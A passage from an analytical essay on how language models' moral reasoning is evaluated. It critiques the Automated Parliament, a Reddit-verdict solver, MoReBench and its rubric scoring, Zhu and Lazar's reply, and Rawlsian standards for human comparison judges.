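Ouwerx and colleagues turned the moral parliament into a design for language models. Each delegate in their Automated Parliament represents one theory and has a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. The generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory. The other delegates' modifiers then revise that answer in turn, each trying to bring it closer to its own theory while keeping it acceptable to the rest. Every delegate's evaluator scores each finished answer from 0 (completely at odds with its theory) to 1 (completely in line with it). The system weights these scores by the credence in each theory, adds them up and picks the answer with the highest total.

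The delegates are supposed to behave as if proportional chances voting will decide the matter, but a sum of scores weighted by credence, not a vote, determines the actual choice. This method is much closer to Maximise Expected Choice-worthiness, with the range from 0 to 1 serving as the common scale that the theories lack.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. People had scored 20 short answers to moral questions under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which gave 60 target scores. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between these targets and the model's scores:

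loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − rᵢⱼ)²

where aᵢⱼ is the human-picked score for answer *j* under theory *i*, and rᵢⱼ is the model's. A low loss means that the model is good at predicting what people think each theory implies about an answer. It doesn't show that a parliament writes better answers, because in this test the parliament wrote none.

| Model | Loss, baseline | Loss, parliament | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
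| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 | 35.2% |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 | 64.3% |

The overall reduction of 57.3% is the average of the three. Only the parliament's evaluators saw the worked examples, which were 40 scored answers. They also gave a separate score for each theory, while Ouwerx and colleagues describe the baseline as giving one value for all three. This second difference is doubtful, because the appendix lists three separate scores per answer for the baselines too. If the result is based on those scores, the examples may be the only real difference between the two sides.

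The models may have learned little more from the examples than that scores tend to be high. The average score in the 40 examples is about 0.7. A rule that gave every answer 0.7 under every theory would have a loss of 4.22, lower than any of the baselines', and would reduce their reported losses by 45% on average. Most of the 57.3% reduction could therefore be achieved without any moral reasoning.

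The examples also showed the models what to score. Without them, Bard gave 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 to an answer that said it was wrong to lie on a résumé, apparently because it was scoring the lie rather than the answer. The ChatGPT figure has a further problem. The baseline scores in the appendix produce a loss of about 5.3, half the reported 10.6.

### A solver for Reddit disputes

In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) combined the views of many people instead of several theories. They used the same Reddit forum as Russo and colleagues. The forum's official verdict on a dispute comes from the most upvoted comment after 18 hours. Munir and colleagues wanted a verdict that took account of all the commenters and gave more weight to those who argued well.

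Their system first has GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read each comment and record whether it attributes harm, intent, empathy and an apology to the person who posted the dispute. The model also scores the quality of the comment's reasoning. For harm and intent, a comment's weight is

weight = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

Each part has a score from 1 to 5, so weights run from 2 to 50. For empathy and apology, scores for ethical principle and fairness replace those for justification and deliberation. A solver program then looks for the combination of four yes-or-no findings that contradicts the least total weight. One comment with a weight of 50 can outweigh nine with a weight of 5 each. No rule links the four findings, so the result is the same as a separate weighted vote on each.

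Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. If there was no unjustified harm, the poster is in the right. If the harm was intentional, the poster is in the wrong, even after an apology. If it was accidental, the verdict depends on whether the poster showed empathy or apologized. So the system takes in many perspectives but applies one moral outlook to them all. A commenter who thinks a sincere apology can make up for intentional harm cannot change that rule.

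Munir and colleagues ran the system on 600 disputes that had divided commenters. It changed the forum's verdict in 372 of them, or 62%, most often by blaming a poster whom the forum had cleared. They call the forum's verdict the majority label, but it comes from one popular comment. That comment may not express the most common view and need not follow any single moral theory, so the 62% doesn't show that several perspectives beat one. The figure also includes every changed verdict, whether or not the change was an improvement.

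Two human checks provide some evidence about quality. In the first, reviewers examined 400 comments (20 from each of 20 disputes) and found that GPT-5.1's reading matched the text in 81% of them. In the second, three reviewers considered 50 disputes, and the solver's verdicts agreed with theirs 86% of the time.

The second check is more favourable to the solver than it first appears. If the solver changed verdicts as often in those 50 disputes as in the full 600, about 31 of its verdicts differed from the forum's. The reviewers agreed with the solver on 43 of the 50, so they would have sided with it against the forum at least 24 times. But they may have known the solver's verdict, since Munir and colleagues mention hiding the forum's verdict and the solver's intermediate findings but not the solver's final verdict. They also describe their reviewers as a small and fairly similar group. A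 stronger test would compare the solver with an unweighted vote of all the comments and hide both verdicts from the reviewers.

### One model against a group

In principle, discussion can also bring in more perspectives. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* compared six models working alone with groups of two or three copies of the same model, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds. The models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for a better overall result.

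The groups were more willing to accept direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five. The odds that a rating would fall above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high after discussion (an estimated effect of 0.594 in log-odds). Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when flipping a switch kills one person to save many.

This suggests that adding participants does not necessarily add perspectives. The copies had no assigned theories to defend, and in the dilemmas about direct harm, discussion moved them towards utilitarian verdicts. A group's answer could therefore be more one-sided than its members' separate answers.

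The experiment can't show whether the groups reasoned better. A utilitarian would welcome many of the new verdicts, but a deontologist would reject them. The groups also produced much more text than the models working alone, so even a clear improvement might come from the extra computation. A fairer baseline would be one model reconsidering its own answer for six rounds.

### A matched baseline

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to rate multi-perspective answers against matched single-perspective ones. Russo and colleagues instead counted values, and Munir and colleagues checked verdicts. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, participants rated how plausible and morally authoritative they found advice that argued for only one side. So the view that multi-perspective answers should be better rests mainly on the philosophical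 argument.

A fair test would have to control for other advantages that multi-perspective answers may have. They tend to be longer, and length alone can raise ratings. They may also benefit from more examples, as in the Automated Parliament, or more computation, as in the group discussions.

The baseline can also be a caricature of its theory. In the sample answers that Ouwerx and colleagues collected for their design, the deontologist gives an unqualified yes when asked whether lying is always wrong, although many deontologists allow exceptions. The utilitarian would stop a bully "only if it improves overall wellbeing" but doesn't try to work out whether it would. A multi-perspective answer should easily beat replies like these.

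A competent consequentialist would give Carol much better advice than the consequences-only answer did. The advice would cover the loan, the value of being able to trust one's friends, and the harm to the husband if Carol had misread the kiss. These are all consequences, so the advice would still argue from a single theory, but it would cover much of what the multi-perspective answer does. The advantage of using several perspectives may well shrink as the single-perspective answers improve.

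A researcher could use the same model, word limit, number of worked examples and amount of computation for both answers. The model would write the multi-perspective answer by drafting one response from each of three theories and then combining them. It would write the baseline by combining three drafts from one theory. Both answers would have to end with a recommendation.

People who hold the theory should then check that they would be willing to defend the baseline answer. Other readers, who don't know which prompt produced which answer, should count the perspectives in each answer, including the model's default answer if the study has one. The researcher can then find baselines that draw on a second theory.

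The two answers may also recommend different actions, in which case raters may choose the one they agree with. To isolate the reasoning, the researcher can separately analyse the pairs that make the same recommendation. But weighing several perspectives may be most valuable when it changes the recommendation, and this analysis leaves those cases out.

### Three groups of raters

Even with a perfectly matched baseline, it is unclear what beating any single perspective means. In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists rate four answers from 1 to 7. Each group gives its own theory's answer a 6 and the other two theories' answers a 3. Everyone gives the fourth answer, which mixes the theories, a 5.

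| Raters | Consequentialist answer | Deontological answer | Virtue-based answer | Mixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Deontologists | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Virtue ethicists | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The mixed answer has the highest average rating, 5 against 4. It also wins 67% of pairwise comparisons with each single-perspective baseline, because two groups in three prefer it. Yet every rater prefers the answer from their own perspective to the mixed one.

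This result will satisfy someone who wants an answer that people with different views can all accept, but not someone who expected good reasoning to persuade people to prefer it to their own theory. A chatbot that guessed each rater's theory and argued from it would do even better, with an average of 6. People who favour several perspectives can fairly reply that such a chatbot would mostly tell raters what they already believed.

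The result also depends on who the raters are. If 60% of them were consequentialists, the consequentialist answer would average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, still below the mixed answer's 5, but it would win 60% of their pairwise comparisons. If more than two-thirds were consequentialists, it would win on both measures. A researcher who reports that a multi-perspective answer won should therefore report the raters' moral views.

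Averaging the groups' scores may not be the way of combining them that people find fairest. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared adding up each group's benefits with multiplying them, a method called the Nash product. Multiplication favours options that leave no group far behind. Participants saw three proposals from a health department, each giving different benefits to three equal-sized groups, and chose the best compromise.

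In one set of scenarios, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units, such as dollars off a medical visit. Benefits of 101, 101 and 1 for three groups have a larger sum than 51 for each group (203 against 153), but a smaller product (10,201 against 132,651). When one proposal had the larger sum and another had the larger product, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

The same preference would help a mixed answer. If everyone had given it 4 instead of 5, its average would only tie with the baselines', but its product would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, against 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 for each baseline. This support is limited because Moore and colleagues asked for the best compromise, which invites people to choose an even split, and because a point on a rating scale isn't a quantity of benefit like a dollar. People might also want a fair compromise when a health department divides its resources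 but still want a friend to take a side.

### Whether listing views avoids a decision

An answer can mention many perspectives without being useful. Carol might read that a consequentialist would look at the outcomes, that a deontologist would stress honesty, and that the choice is hers. Raters might find this answer balanced and thoughtful even though it doesn't help her decide.

Such an answer falls short of the standard because a multi-perspective answer has to reach a conclusion. The answer that advised Carol to speak in private before the signing reached one, and it used the competing considerations to decide how she should speak. When a case is too close for a firm recommendation, the answer can still name the fact that would settle it. For example, if Denise once said she would never want to know about an affair, Carol would have a strong reason to stay silent.

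A deeper form of the objection is that, if the theories have no common scale, an answer that puts Denise's claim to the truth above the risk of misjudging her husband uses weights that none of the theories supplied. The answer may therefore depend on another, unstated moral theory. Parliaments have a related weakness. As Ouwerx and colleagues note, Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament's choices can be inconsistent from one decision to the next. Carol's delegates might prefer telling Denise over staying silent, staying silent over confronting the husband, and confronting the husband over telling Denise.

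Defenders can accept that the weights are open to dispute. People often make trade-offs like Carol's without an agreed scale, and an answer that states its top priority gives readers something specific to disagree with. But defenders still need to show that the answer reaches a decision. A rating study can check this by asking raters what Carol should do according to the answer. If raters name different actions, the answer has no clear conclusion, even if they find it balanced.

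## The view that preference is the wrong measure

Raters can prefer a badly reasoned answer even when the baseline is matched and the human answer is carefully chosen. Suppose a chatbot warmly advises Carol to tell Denise because secrets always come out in the end. Many people would like this advice, but its only reason is false, since plenty of affairs stay secret. It also ignores the chance that Carol misread what she saw. Critics of preference ratings therefore want evaluators to check answers against written criteria, or to test whether the reasons a model gives affect its answers.

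### Moral performance and moral competence

In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, a model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it also bases them on morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher at the university who co-wrote the paper, told the site that recent studies had led many researchers to credit models with moral expertise. He said that conclusion "assumes more than plausible-sounding advice".

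Two imaginary chatbots show why ratings can't detect the difference. Both send Carol the same multi-perspective answer, word for word, so raters have no basis for scoring the answers differently. But if Denise had once said that she would never want to know about an affair, one chatbot would change its advice. The other would still advise Carol to tell her, because most of the advice columns in its training data favour honesty. Better blinding or more raters wouldn't help, because the chatbots differ only in what they would say about another case.

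Nobody can rate every answer in advance, so a developer needs some reason to expect good answers in unrated cases. Someone who trusts blind ratings can reply that both chatbots advised Carol well in her case, but the same advice might be wrong for a user whose friend had asked never to be told. Haas and colleagues argue that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". UAB Reporter gives organ transplant allocation as a use that calls for such evidence.

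### Changing the details of a case

Haas and colleagues propose that evaluators write new moral questions, because models have already seen the standard ones and the published commentary on them. The new questions should mislead a model that only predicts which answer people want. Evaluators should also repeat each case in different words and formats. According to UAB Reporter, the paper cites an experiment in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply.

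An evaluator can also change details of a case, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. An evaluator could move Carol's visit to the hotel bar from Monday to Tuesday and check that the advice stays the same, then add that Denise asked never to be told and check that the model takes her request into account. A model that always recommends honesty would pass the first check and fail the second.

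Models sometimes respond to irrelevant details. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues (2026) in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

These tests don't require a correct answer to the whole dilemma, but the evaluator still has to decide which details matter. It is easy to decide that the day of the week doesn't. But suppose Carol has always disliked the husband. Some people would say this gives her a reason to doubt her own judgement, and others would say it doesn't affect what Denise is owed. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that norms vary between cultures and suggest that a global initiative may have to develop separate evaluations for them. Wording and mood also sway people, so it is hard to judge a model's inconsistency without giving people the same variations.

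Snoswell and colleagues reach a similar view by starting from the idea of a reasonable person. They argue that in a society where people disagree about morality, we expect other people's verdicts to fall within an acceptable range, not to match our own. We also expect their reasons to be adequate, their judgements to be consistent across similar cases, and their mistakes to be understandable. A rating of one answer can help assess its verdict and reasons, but consistency and patterns of error appear only across many answers.

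Snoswell and colleagues add that a stated reason is worth little unless the model would treat it as binding in similar cases. In the 69 papers they surveyed, researchers asked for justifications in 33 and assessed the quality of the reasoning in 27, but never investigated whether the verdicts were really based on the justifications. Snoswell and colleagues also criticize relying on people's subjective impressions of quality. They would rather break moral justification into steps and compare models with expert humans at each one.

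Snoswell and colleagues also object that evaluators in this field usually give the model a short case in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for it. Carol's case, for example, is a few sentences that mention the kiss, the friendship, the mortgage and little else. In a harder test, the model would have to pick out the signing date as relevant from months of messages between Carol and Denise. Snoswell and colleagues regard the work of Kilov and colleagues on identifying and weighing moral features as a step toward this kind of test.

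### How MoReBench turns criteria into a score

A rubric has the narrower job of checking whether the written reasoning covers what it should. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest rubric-based test of moral reasoning discussed here, contains 1,000 dilemmas averaging 195 words. In 59% of them a person wants advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide what to do itself.

Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. For each dilemma, one expert wrote a list of criteria for good reasoning, a second expert revised it, and the research team reviewed the result. The lists contain 23,018 criteria, an average of 23 per dilemma. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations fit together, helps the person decide, and avoids harmful advice.

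The experts gave each criterion a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for a critical fault, with no zero. One dilemma is about a Himalayan climbing team that hopes to collect medical data near a summit. Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 3 points for considering that Alex's symptoms could signal danger for the others and 2 for noting that turning back would put the grant funding at risk. It loses 3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

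An AI judge then decides, yes or no, whether the answer meets each criterion. To choose the judge, Chiu and colleagues compared several models' decisions with those of human experts on 7,176 pairs of an answer and a criterion. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" decisions, and scored each model by its lowest result across five groups of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 77.5 out of 100 and cost $156. Chiu and colleagues chose OpenAI's smaller GPT-oss-120b, which scored 76.3 and cost $1.91. The judge therefore makes a fair number of mistakes, in addition to having the general biases of AI judges.

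An answer gets credit for every positive criterion it meets and every negative one it avoids. Its score is the credit it earns as a percentage of the credit available:

score = 100 × Σⱼ |wⱼ| cⱼ / Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, |wⱼ| is that weight without its sign, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer earns the credit and 0 if it doesn't. The model's overall score is its average over all the dilemmas. Because long answers have more chances to meet criteria, Chiu and colleagues also report a version that multiplies the average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. A model that scored 60 with answers of 2,000 characters would get 30.

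Here is an invented rubric for Carol's case, much shorter than a real one, applied to the three answers from the start of the discussion.

| Criterion | Weight | Consequences-only answer | Multi-perspective answer | Ordinary person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that Denise could lose money if she signs | +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognizes Denise's claim to the truth, whatever the consequences | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
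| Notes that Carol may not know the whole story | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Notes that telling Denise may damage the friendship | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises Carol to blackmail the husband | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit, out of 14 | | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| Score | | 71 | 93 | 50 |

The ordinary person wrote, "if it was me I'd want to know". A generous judge could count that as recognizing Denise's claim to the truth, which would raise the score from 50 to 64. The advice not to tell her by text gets no points, although Carol might find it the most useful sentence in any of the answers. A different expert could easily have included a criterion for tact. So a rubric still depends on personal judgement, but it puts that judgement in writing before anyone sees the answers, where other people can dispute it.

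A blank page would score 21 on this rubric because it doesn't recommend blackmail. On the Himalayan rubric it would score about 12, since avoiding the negative criteria is worth 6 of the 51 points. This may partly explain why models did best at avoiding harm. On average, the 14 models that Chiu and colleagues tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about harmful advice but only 48% of those about integrating the considerations. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, than its table of results.)

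### Whether the scores follow the quality of the reasoning

To check their rubrics, Chiu and colleagues had experts write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, at low, medium and high quality. The scores differed significantly between the levels. Another group of experts wrote high-quality answers defending the opposite conclusions, and these scored about the same as the first group's (0.55 and 0.53). This is good evidence that the rubrics reward more than agreement with a verdict. A rater who thinks Carol should stay silent may mark down a well-argued case for telling Denise, but a rubric can avoid that.

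The models' scores had almost no correlation with users' votes on *Chatbot Arena* or with scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge (*r* between −0.245 and 0.216). This fits the view that preference and good moral reasoning are different things. However, *Chatbot Arena* covers all kinds of requests, not just moral ones, and with only 14 models a moderate correlation could easily go undetected.

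Larger models didn't reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same company. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest before the correction for length. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while small ones spell out each step and so meet more criteria. If that is right, the uncorrected score partly measures how much of its reasoning a model writes down.

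These main results come from the models' thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer, although some companies supply only a summary of it. A trace need not reflect what determined the verdict, so scoring it may not reveal the reasons behind the answer. Models with better traces also didn't clearly write better final answers. The correlation was 0.21 before the length correction and 0.47 after it, and neither figure was statistically significant. A rubric can show that Carol's chatbot mentioned Denise's claim to the truth, but finding out whether that claim affected the verdict requires changing the case.

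### Rubrics for particular moral theories

MoReBench-Theory, a separate set of 150 dilemmas, tests whether a model can reason within a named moral theory. It has 30 dilemmas for each of five theories. Three are Kantian deontology, Benthamite act utilitarianism and Aristotelian virtue ethics. The other two, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism, base morality on what people could agree to. Under Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Gauthier's theory derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to for their mutual benefit.

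The experts wrote these rubrics strictly from the viewpoint of the assigned theory, and the models were told to reason within it. In Carol's case, a utilitarian rubric might give credit for counting the husband's distress along with Denise's, and a contractualist one for asking whether Denise could reasonably reject a principle that lets friends keep such secrets.

On average, models scored 65.9 on Kantian deontology and 64.8 on utilitarianism, but 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on contractarianism. Individual models varied much more, with contractarianism scores ranging from 27.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 72.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models may know Kantian deontology and utilitarianism better because academic writing discusses them more. But each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, so the experts may have written stricter criteria for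 virtue ethics.

Rubrics like these would also be useful in a study that compares multi-perspective answers with single-perspective baselines. If a deontological baseline meets few of the criteria that an expert in deontology wrote, beating it is weak evidence that using several perspectives improves an answer.

### Giving models the philosophers' task

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar replied that MoReBench makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. The philosophers who wrote its rubrics listed everything they thought a good analysis should contain, while the models wrote ordinary answers and lost credit for each item they left out. Few people would want advice that made 23 separate points about telling a friend. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics themselves for 100 of the dilemmas. MoReBench's AI judge then checked whether each of the philosophers' criteria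 matched a point in the model's rubric.

| Model | Score of the model's open-ended answers | Human criteria captured by the model's rubric (weighted %) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The first three are frontier models, among the most capable of their time, and the other four are much smaller. The frontier models' rubrics captured 83.6–89.0% of the human criteria, while their open-ended answers scored only 68.2–71.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of what the philosophers thought relevant, even if they don't put all of it into one answer.

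The models' rubrics also contained points the philosophers had missed. In one dilemma, a music journalist is deciding whether to write an anniversary article on a favourite band after allegations against its singer. Only GPT-5.4's rubric listed the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band as a possible source of bias, while only the philosopher's included the possibility that the other band members were blameless. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the model's rubric and 2,542 found only in the human's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

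Much of that difference comes from advice about how to reason, such as linking the argument to its conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar accept that some people would not count such advice as a moral consideration. Excluding the categories for practical wisdom and awareness of uncertainty reduces the models' lead to 2,360 points against 1,715, about 1.4 to 1. The philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models on consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878).

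### Rewriting the criteria

Zhu and Lazar also argue that the human criteria are often needlessly hard to meet. In one dilemma, a student wants to keep a German shepherd in a college dormitory. The human criterion required an answer that "honestly assesses" whether a small room is "a suitable and humane environment" for a large, active dog. A model wrote a similar criterion about the dog's welfare and whether the dormitory would suit it. The AI judge decided that the same answer failed the human criterion but met the model's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models'.

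MoReBench's experts were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, rather than criteria specific to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human-written criteria for the 500 published dilemmas and rewrite those that failed this requirement, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reviewer. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. The mean score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, almost entirely because of the rewritten criteria.

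One original criterion concerned a person who doesn't want to take the medication their therapist recommends. To meet it, an answer had to describe the bad precedent the person would set by habitually ignoring the therapist's advice. To meet the new version, an answer must discuss the significance of the therapist's recommendation, given the person's worsening condition, and the person's reasons for hesitating. A sensible answer could easily leave out the point about precedent, so this change seems fair. But the new criterion is much easier to meet, because almost any relevant answer would discuss the recommendation and the hesitation.

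### Whether the reply shows good reasoning

The small models' results are a problem for the reply. On open-ended answers, the frontier models scored 15 points higher than the small ones on average, but they led by only 3 points on capture. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended answers scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have enough moral knowledge. That may be true, but a measure on which these models all score about the same is little help in choosing which one to ask for advice. Carol needs a model that can use the relevant considerations to reach a sensible recommendation, as well as list them.

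The AI judge may also have counted loose matches. A general item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could seem to match many specific criteria. A longer list also has more chances to match, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, against the philosophers' 23. When Zhu and Lazar compared the wording of the rubrics automatically over all 500 dilemmas, they found a close match for only 53.5% of the philosophers' points. They warn that this method can miss criteria that express the same concern in different words, so the true figure is probably between 53.5% and the judge's figure. Comparing each human rubric with a model's rubric for an unrelated dilemma would help show how lenient the judge is. If the judge still found many matches, the high capture figures would be weak evidence that the models had identified the philosophers' points.

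Rewriting the criteria has a similar weakness. The models scored between 84.2 and 91.8 on the rewritten criteria, compared with 63.4 to 75.1 on the originals. Google's small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (88.9) and higher than Claude Sonnet 4 (84.2). Gemma had already outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on the original criteria, so the rewriting did not cause that result. But it left less room for better reasoning to show, because a criterion that nearly every answer meets can't separate good answers from weak ones.

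Chiu and colleagues had also told their experts that each criterion should be "highly specific to the moral case". This instruction can conflict with the one about generality, and GPT-5.4 checked only for generality. The share of criteria that fail also depends on which model judges them. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% of the human criteria and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rejected 30%. Only 24% were rejected by all three of GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rewrite limited to those criteria would have changed far fewer and presumably raised scores by less.

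Models did the judging, matching and rewriting in this reply, even though the dispute is about whether models recognize good moral reasoning. All three judges rated the human criteria as less general than those from any of the 14 models, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. But the judges could share a preference for the way models write. Philosophers who didn't know the source of each criterion could check a sample of the rewrites and say whether each rewrite corrected a fault or removed a substantive demand.

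Zhu and Lazar argue persuasively that a score of 70 on the original rubrics is not evidence of poor reasoning, since a good answer may leave out many of the points a philosopher happened to list. Their claim that models reason well has less support. For someone in Carol's position, the most important question is whether a recommendation follows from the considerations the model has weighed, and Zhu and Lazar concede that rubrics of this kind can't properly test that.

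### What a human would score

Even a perfect rubric would not show how the models compare with people. Zhu and Lazar say that, because people have not done the same task, nobody can tell whether meeting 60% of a human-written rubric is better or worse than human performance. The philosophers who wrote the criteria might not meet all of them in their own answers, especially after another expert had added more. Yet Zhu and Lazar also write in the paper that small models can reach "human-level scores" on MoReBench, a claim that, by their own argument, cannot be supported without human scores.

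The expert answers to the 30 dilemmas are a partial substitute, but it isn't clear what scale their scores use. If 0.53 and 0.55 are fractions of the maximum, the experts' best answers scored about 54 out of 100, lower than any of the 13 models on the original criteria. But the paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, and on that scale the same figures would be about 77 out of 100, higher than all 13 models. The experts also wrote to a target of about 500 words, so a fair comparison would give the models the same target.

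A proper test would have people and models answer the same dilemmas under the same instructions, and the judge would score the answers without knowing which came from people. This would reduce the influence of raters' tastes, but it would still need human reference answers, and the result would depend on who wrote them. In the invented example, the ordinary person scored 50, but a philosopher who took as much care as the MoReBench experts in answering Carol would probably have scored much higher.

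## Which human is the standard

The meaning of "better than a human" depends on which humans the chatbot is compared with. Aharoni and colleagues used philosophy students, Dillion and colleagues used a representative sample of Americans and then a newspaper's ethics columnist, and Kilov and colleagues used online workers and professional philosophers. If a chatbot beats the representative sample, Carol can expect better advice from it than from a stranger. If it beats the columnist, she can expect better advice than from a professional. A friend who knows Denise might still give better advice than the chatbot or the columnist.

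Tests that don't use raters vary just as much. Snoswell and colleagues found that the 52 papers comparing models with a reference standard used anything from crowdsourced annotations to expert judgements. A report that a model matches humans can therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

Even "the average person" is ambiguous when people write their answers. A researcher can average a hundred scores but not a hundred letters of advice, and so has to pick one letter. The letter with the middle rating would be the closest thing to an average, but researchers usually pick one of the best.

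### What "thoughtful" might require

A researcher who wants a typical thoughtful human needs a definition of "thoughtful" that doesn't depend on liking the person's answer. The philosopher John Rawls offered one in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). To find a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests, he proposed starting from the judgements of people he called competent moral judges.

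For Rawls, a competent judge does not need more than normal intelligence. He knows ordinary facts about the world, the likely results of common actions, and the particular facts of the case. He is reasonable, meaning he follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to reconsider, and knows his own prejudices well enough to allow for them. He also has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, either from his own life or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them.

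Rawls's standard doesn't require expertise. Carol's plain-spoken friend could meet it without having read any philosophy, and although a professor of ethics may well be a competent judge, the professorship isn't what makes them one. The standard is still higher than the average, because a representative sample includes people who are careless or prejudiced, such as a friend who had always disliked the husband and never corrected for that dislike.

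Rawls also insisted that a judge's competence not be defined by the verdicts they give or the principles they hold. He wanted to test moral principles against competent judges' verdicts, and the test would be circular if he had chosen the judges for accepting those principles. A rating study can be circular in the same way. Aharoni and colleagues' assistants ranked the students' passages partly by how much they agreed with them. That hardly matters for armed robbery, which nearly everyone condemns, but in Carol's case it could turn the human reference answer into a statement of the researchers' own view.

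Rawls also restricted which verdicts count. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked carefully into the facts and let everyone concerned state their side, and must feel sure of the answer. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict in similar cases. The judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying moral principles, again to avoid circularity. The conflict must also be real, which excludes hypothetical cases.

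The human answers in the rating studies mostly fail these conditions. Students and online workers wrote about people they would never meet, and none of them could ask the husband for his side. A philosopher who works out Carol's duty from contractualism fails the condition about principles. The columnist comes closest to meeting the conditions, because the letters describe real problems, but he normally has only the letter-writer's account.

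However, it would be a mistake to adopt all of Rawls's conditions. His description of the judge is more useful here than his restrictions on the verdicts. If competent people disagreed about Carol's case, he would not count any of their verdicts as considered judgements, yet an evaluator most wants to see good reasoning in cases that divide careful people. His considered judgements are also preferences with no reasons attached, and raters need reasons to compare.

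That description isn't neutral either. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, argues that Rawls's results were more doctrinaire than a method promising objectivity should have allowed. Someone from a tradition that prizes obedience to elders might disagree that being willing to reconsider makes someone a better moral judge. Still, a researcher can state the characteristics in advance and let readers dispute them. The researcher could ask writers to answer factual questions about the case, give the best reason against their own advice, and describe what the husband stands to lose, then exclude those who can't, whatever they think Carol should do.

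### Six models, lay people and philosophers

Kilov and colleagues put lay people and philosophers into the same comparison. Every writer, human or model, used the same form to list up to five morally relevant features of the case, give each a weight (adding up to 100), explain why each one mattered, recommend an action, and name any further information that would help. Raters then compared two completed forms by answering one question about each of the form's five parts.

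The answer format affects what "human" means here, because few people would advise Carol by assigning 40 points to the mortgage and 15 to the friendship. Language models readily write in whatever format a prompt asks for, so this format may have suited them better than it suited the lay writers.

The first experiment used 12 cases from four published collections. One was the Heinz problem, in which a man's dying wife needs a drug that a druggist sells for ten times what it costs to make. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V3. Each was compared with the lay answers on five questions, making 30 comparisons. The 590 raters significantly favoured the model in 13 of them and the lay answer in none. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results. GPT-4o did best, leading on every question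 except the one about clear conclusions, where only Llama 3.3 was ahead.

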